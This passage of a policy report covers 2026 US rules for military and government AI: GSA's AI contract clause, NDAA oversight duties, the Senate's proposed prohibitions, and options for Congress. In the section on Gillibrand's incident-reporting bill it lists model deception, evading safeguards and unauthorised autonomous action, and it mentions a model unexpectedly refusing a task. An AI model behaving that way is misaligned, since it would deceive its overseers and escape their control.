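Government pressure can also make a company change its mind. According to MeriTalk, the 17 former security officials who wrote to the D.C. Circuit in October warned that the September ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor". A company may abandon a limit because it has become unprofitable, or because an official has threatened the company's other business. In the second case, the reversal is weak evidence of how seriously the company took the limit.

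## Rules made by Congress and procurement agencies

Neither Anthropic's restrictions nor Hegseth's demand was a lasting rule, because a company can drop a limit under pressure and a defence secretary can rewrite a memorandum. During 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) finished a standard clause for AI contracts, without the parts that most resembled the Pentagon's demand. Members of Congress also tried to add limits on military AI to the annual defence bill. The bill was stuck in the Senate in July, when its status was last confirmed.

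### GSA's first draft

GSA runs long-term contracts, called schedules, through which agencies across the government buy commercial products. On 6 March, a week after Anthropic's deadline, it published a draft clause for AI purchases. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an "irrevocable", royalty-free licence to use a supplier's model "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would have lasted only as long as the contract, so "irrevocable" meant that the supplier could not withdraw it before the contract ended.

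Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA did not define that phrase, but it presumably meant any rule the supplier had chosen that the law did not require. The next sentence of the draft specified that this did not oblige the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier would therefore apparently have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful requests, but could have kept a refusal it had trained into the model.

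The clause overrode a supplier's conflicting terms, even if the supplier was a developer with no government contract. The contractor was responsible for the developer's compliance. Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have been responsible for the compliance of an AI developer whose click-through terms it could not negotiate.

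The same article argues that GSA was turning the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic into a standard term for every AI supplier. That describes the licence fairly, except that the draft's last paragraph let an agency and a contractor revise the licence for a particular order if both agreed. An agency that badly wanted a model could therefore still have accepted a limit on its use.

Suppliers would have had less choice about the clause as a whole. Companies already on a GSA schedule would have had 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts, according to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026).

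### What changed after the comments

GSA took comments on the first draft until 3 April and published a second draft on 17 June. The law firm Jenner & Block's alert, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, reports that the second draft removed both the "any lawful" licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence covered only the work described in the contract or order, and only features that the supplier already sold commercially.

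PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but asked for further changes. GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and a demand for "unbiased" models among the main complaints from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies seem to have worried less about usage policies after GSA dropped the two provisions that most directly overrode them.

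GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its regulations before completing formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* confirms that the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and that formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, will follow. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedules in an update on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It is unconfirmed whether the update went ahead on that date.

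The final clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where they conflict. It probably also keeps the narrower licence, because Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the main changes since June without mentioning a return of either the "any lawful" licence or the ban on refusals.

The clause's effect on a usage policy would depend on what an agency orders. A supplier's ban on mass surveillance would not conflict with an order for software that summarises benefit claims, but if an order described analysing Americans' location records, the clause would probably override the ban. A supplier that wants to keep a limit would therefore have to read each order before accepting it, and an agency could try to write orders broad enough to cover every lawful use.

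The clause also addresses some of the Pentagon's worries about Claude without requiring a supplier to give up its limits. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists a requirement for 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. Under the text quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government can suspend use of a model at any time, and the contractor must report within seven days any change that materially weakens safety guardrails or performance. Emil Michael feared that Anthropic would add restrictions to a later version. It is less clear that a contractor would have to report those within seven days, unless they counted as worse performance.

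The clause applies to GSA's own contracting, so it does not govern the agreements the Pentagon signs directly with AI companies for its classified networks.

### Why a contract clause is a poor substitute for a law

GSA narrowed its claim from every lawful use to only the work in the contract within about three months. Congress did not vote on either version, and GSA can rescind the current one just as easily. But GSA published its drafts and changed them in response to criticism, whereas the Pentagon has kept most of its AI contracts secret.

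A contract also gives rights mainly to the parties that sign it. If an agency breaks a supplier's terms by using its model to search a woman's location records, she normally cannot sue for breach of contract. The supplier could, but it may not know about the search and may not want to upset a large customer.

Administrations can also use purchasing to pursue aims that have little to do with the product. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In early drafts, GSA turned this into a ban on favouring "ideological dogmas". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of this language, saying the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (FedScoop, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026).

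But GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told FedScoop that officials could use this to reject suppliers whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left much less room for political pressure than the drafts, but said an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

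Contracts have advantages over legislation. GSA put its clause into effect less than eight months after the first draft, and officials can adjust notice periods or security rules for a particular product, while Congress would be slow to update such details. A contract is less suitable for deciding whether the military may track Americans, because most of the people affected are not parties to it.

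### What Congress has required so far

Congress makes most of its rules for military AI in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), shows that recent acts have mostly required the Pentagon to report what it does. Since the 2024 act, the Pentagon has had to brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2025 act added annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must also notify Congress in writing, with reasons, within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements.

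These duties help legislators find out about a decision after the Pentagon has made it. They do not forbid any weapon or any use of a model.

The 2026 act also required the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. "Major" means a system with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A targeting tool for 50 specialists might not have to be assessed.

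### The defence bills for 2027

The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 goes further. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 SASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2026) identifies it as S. 4784. Its provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow language that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced, the Arms Control Association reports.

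Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes three prohibitions. The military could not use AI or autonomous technology:

- to launch nuclear weapons;
- to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment";
- to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

The bill would also write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, with testing requirements and a central store of incident reports, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

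The second prohibition is weaker than Anthropic's restriction on lethal autonomous warfare. It takes its wording from Directive 3000.09, so a weapon that finds its own targets within limits a commander sets could remain legal unless the bill defines "appropriate" more strictly. But Hegseth could no longer relax the standard without Congress.

The Senate text appears stricter on surveillance than Anthropic's terms. According to Bloomberg Law's summary, the ban protects anyone in the country, including foreigners, and applies even when the surveillance is not "mass". Without exceptions, it could stop military investigators from using AI to follow a suspected spy on an American base, so negotiators would have good reason to narrow it.

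Earlier attempts to legislate on these subjects had failed. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill to deny funds for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but neither chamber passed it. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying many kinds of personal data without a court order. The Senate did not vote on it. Because the bill restricted access to the data, it would have applied regardless of which software an agency used.

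The House's defence bill for 2027 leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee included in it a section headed "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems" and another on deploying new models rapidly. The bill would set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. In June, Representative Valerie Foushee submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee (2026) that listed autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance among the risks of advanced AI. It is unconfirmed whether the House adopted it.

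The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, a Senate vote to begin debate had failed, 50–46. Democrats blocked it over the bill's funding level and Trump's military actions involving Iran, not over the AI provisions. The Senate may have taken up the bill since then, but this is unconfirmed. It would have to pass its own version and agree a final text with the House, so the prohibitions could still be dropped.

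### Incident reports and limits on designations

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, introduced on 2 June, would instead require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. These include "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evading safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and a marked increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee, and no later action is confirmed.

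A reporting duty would use a developer's knowledge of its model without giving the developer a say over operations. It could also work against a supplier, because the list of behaviour that must be reported ends with any other behaviour that poses a significant risk to the department's operations. That might include a model unexpectedly refusing a task in combat. In that case, Anthropic would have had to report such a refusal, and officials could have cited the report as evidence that Claude was unreliable.

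Congress has made less progress on protecting American companies from designation as supply chain risks. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that a House committee voted down one amendment responding to the dispute. A supporter argued that Anthropic wanted "reasonable guardrails" and that the Pentagon had threatened to blacklist it for asking. An opponent objected, "We haven't even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence as a body." The amendment's sponsor and exact wording are unconfirmed, and so is whether either defence bill limits such designations.

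Congress could amend Section 4713 by replacing "any person" with "adversary" or by requiring a deceptive or hostile purpose. Either small change would bring the statute close to Judge Henderson's reading, under which openly limiting a product is not manipulation.

### Where the companies and the Pentagon stand

Amodei's complaint that surveillance law has not kept up with AI is an argument for Congress to act. OpenAI has said it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, but has not specified which uses it means. A law would benefit both Anthropic and OpenAI commercially, since no competitor could win a contract by offering to do what the law forbade.

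The Pentagon's position on the Senate's three prohibitions is unconfirmed. Hegseth's January strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which suggests that he would resist anything that slowed the department down. But the department argued in its case against Anthropic that only the law should limit how the military uses AI, which makes it awkward for the department to object when Congress proposes to change the law.

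### Three kinds of rule

Congress could ban certain uses of AI, require suppliers to accept every lawful use, or protect suppliers that refuse. Each rule would have a different effect on a request like the Army command's for the names linked to two million phones.

If the Senate's ban became law without a relevant exception, the request would be illegal regardless of the supplier or its terms, because naming the owners and finding out where they sleep is profiling people in the United States. All-lawful-uses clauses would no longer cover the request, so OpenAI or Google could refuse it without breaking their agreements.

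The command's lawyers would still decide first whether the ban applied. A court could review their decision only if someone had standing to sue, and in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court turned away people who could not show that the government was monitoring them. Such a statute can cover classified work as fully as unclassified work, but inspectors general and the congressional committees would have to do most of the checking. They could demand documents, and Congress could cut off money. To give the phone owners their own remedy, Congress would have to create a right to sue and find a way to tell them about the search.

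Under a duty to accept lawful uses, like the one in GSA's March draft, the command would need only its lawyers' opinion that the request was legal. A supplier that disagreed could take a contract dispute to a board or court, but under ordinary federal contracts it must usually keep working in the meantime. The government could enforce the duty by ending the contract or withholding payment. Private whistleblowers might also be able to enforce it, because the Office of Management and Budget had called compliance "material" to payment. Mondaq warned that this could expose contractors to triple damages under the False Claims Act, which lets individuals sue on the government's behalf. The phone owners would have no similar way to enforce a limit on the government.

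Such a duty could extend to classified contracts, though the supplier often could not see what it was supporting. GSA's draft would have limited what suppliers could see on unclassified systems too, by requiring "eyes off" handling, which restricts their staff from reviewing government data. The duty is much easier to defend if Congress has already banned the worst uses, because otherwise suppliers must help with whatever the law has failed to address.

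A protected right to refuse would let Anthropic turn down the command's request. The Pentagon could then cancel the contract and buy from someone else, but it could not bar the company from unrelated work, label it a security threat or compel it to deliver. Anthropic would enforce this right itself, and it would have the money and the motive to sue. It would not need to know about secret operations, because it would notice a penalty, although the government might use classified evidence to justify it.

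The main difficulty would be proving officials' motives. Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit drew opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive from much the same events. Congress could make this easier by borrowing from 10 U.S.C. § 4701, which protects defence contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. Employees need only show that the report contributed to the reprisal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

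The right would also need an exception allowing the Pentagon to order contractors to remove a model from military software. An exception limited to particular systems would be enough. If the exception covered any "national security" reason, the company would be about as exposed as it is now. Even a well-drafted right would not protect the owners of the two million phones if the command could send its request to another model.
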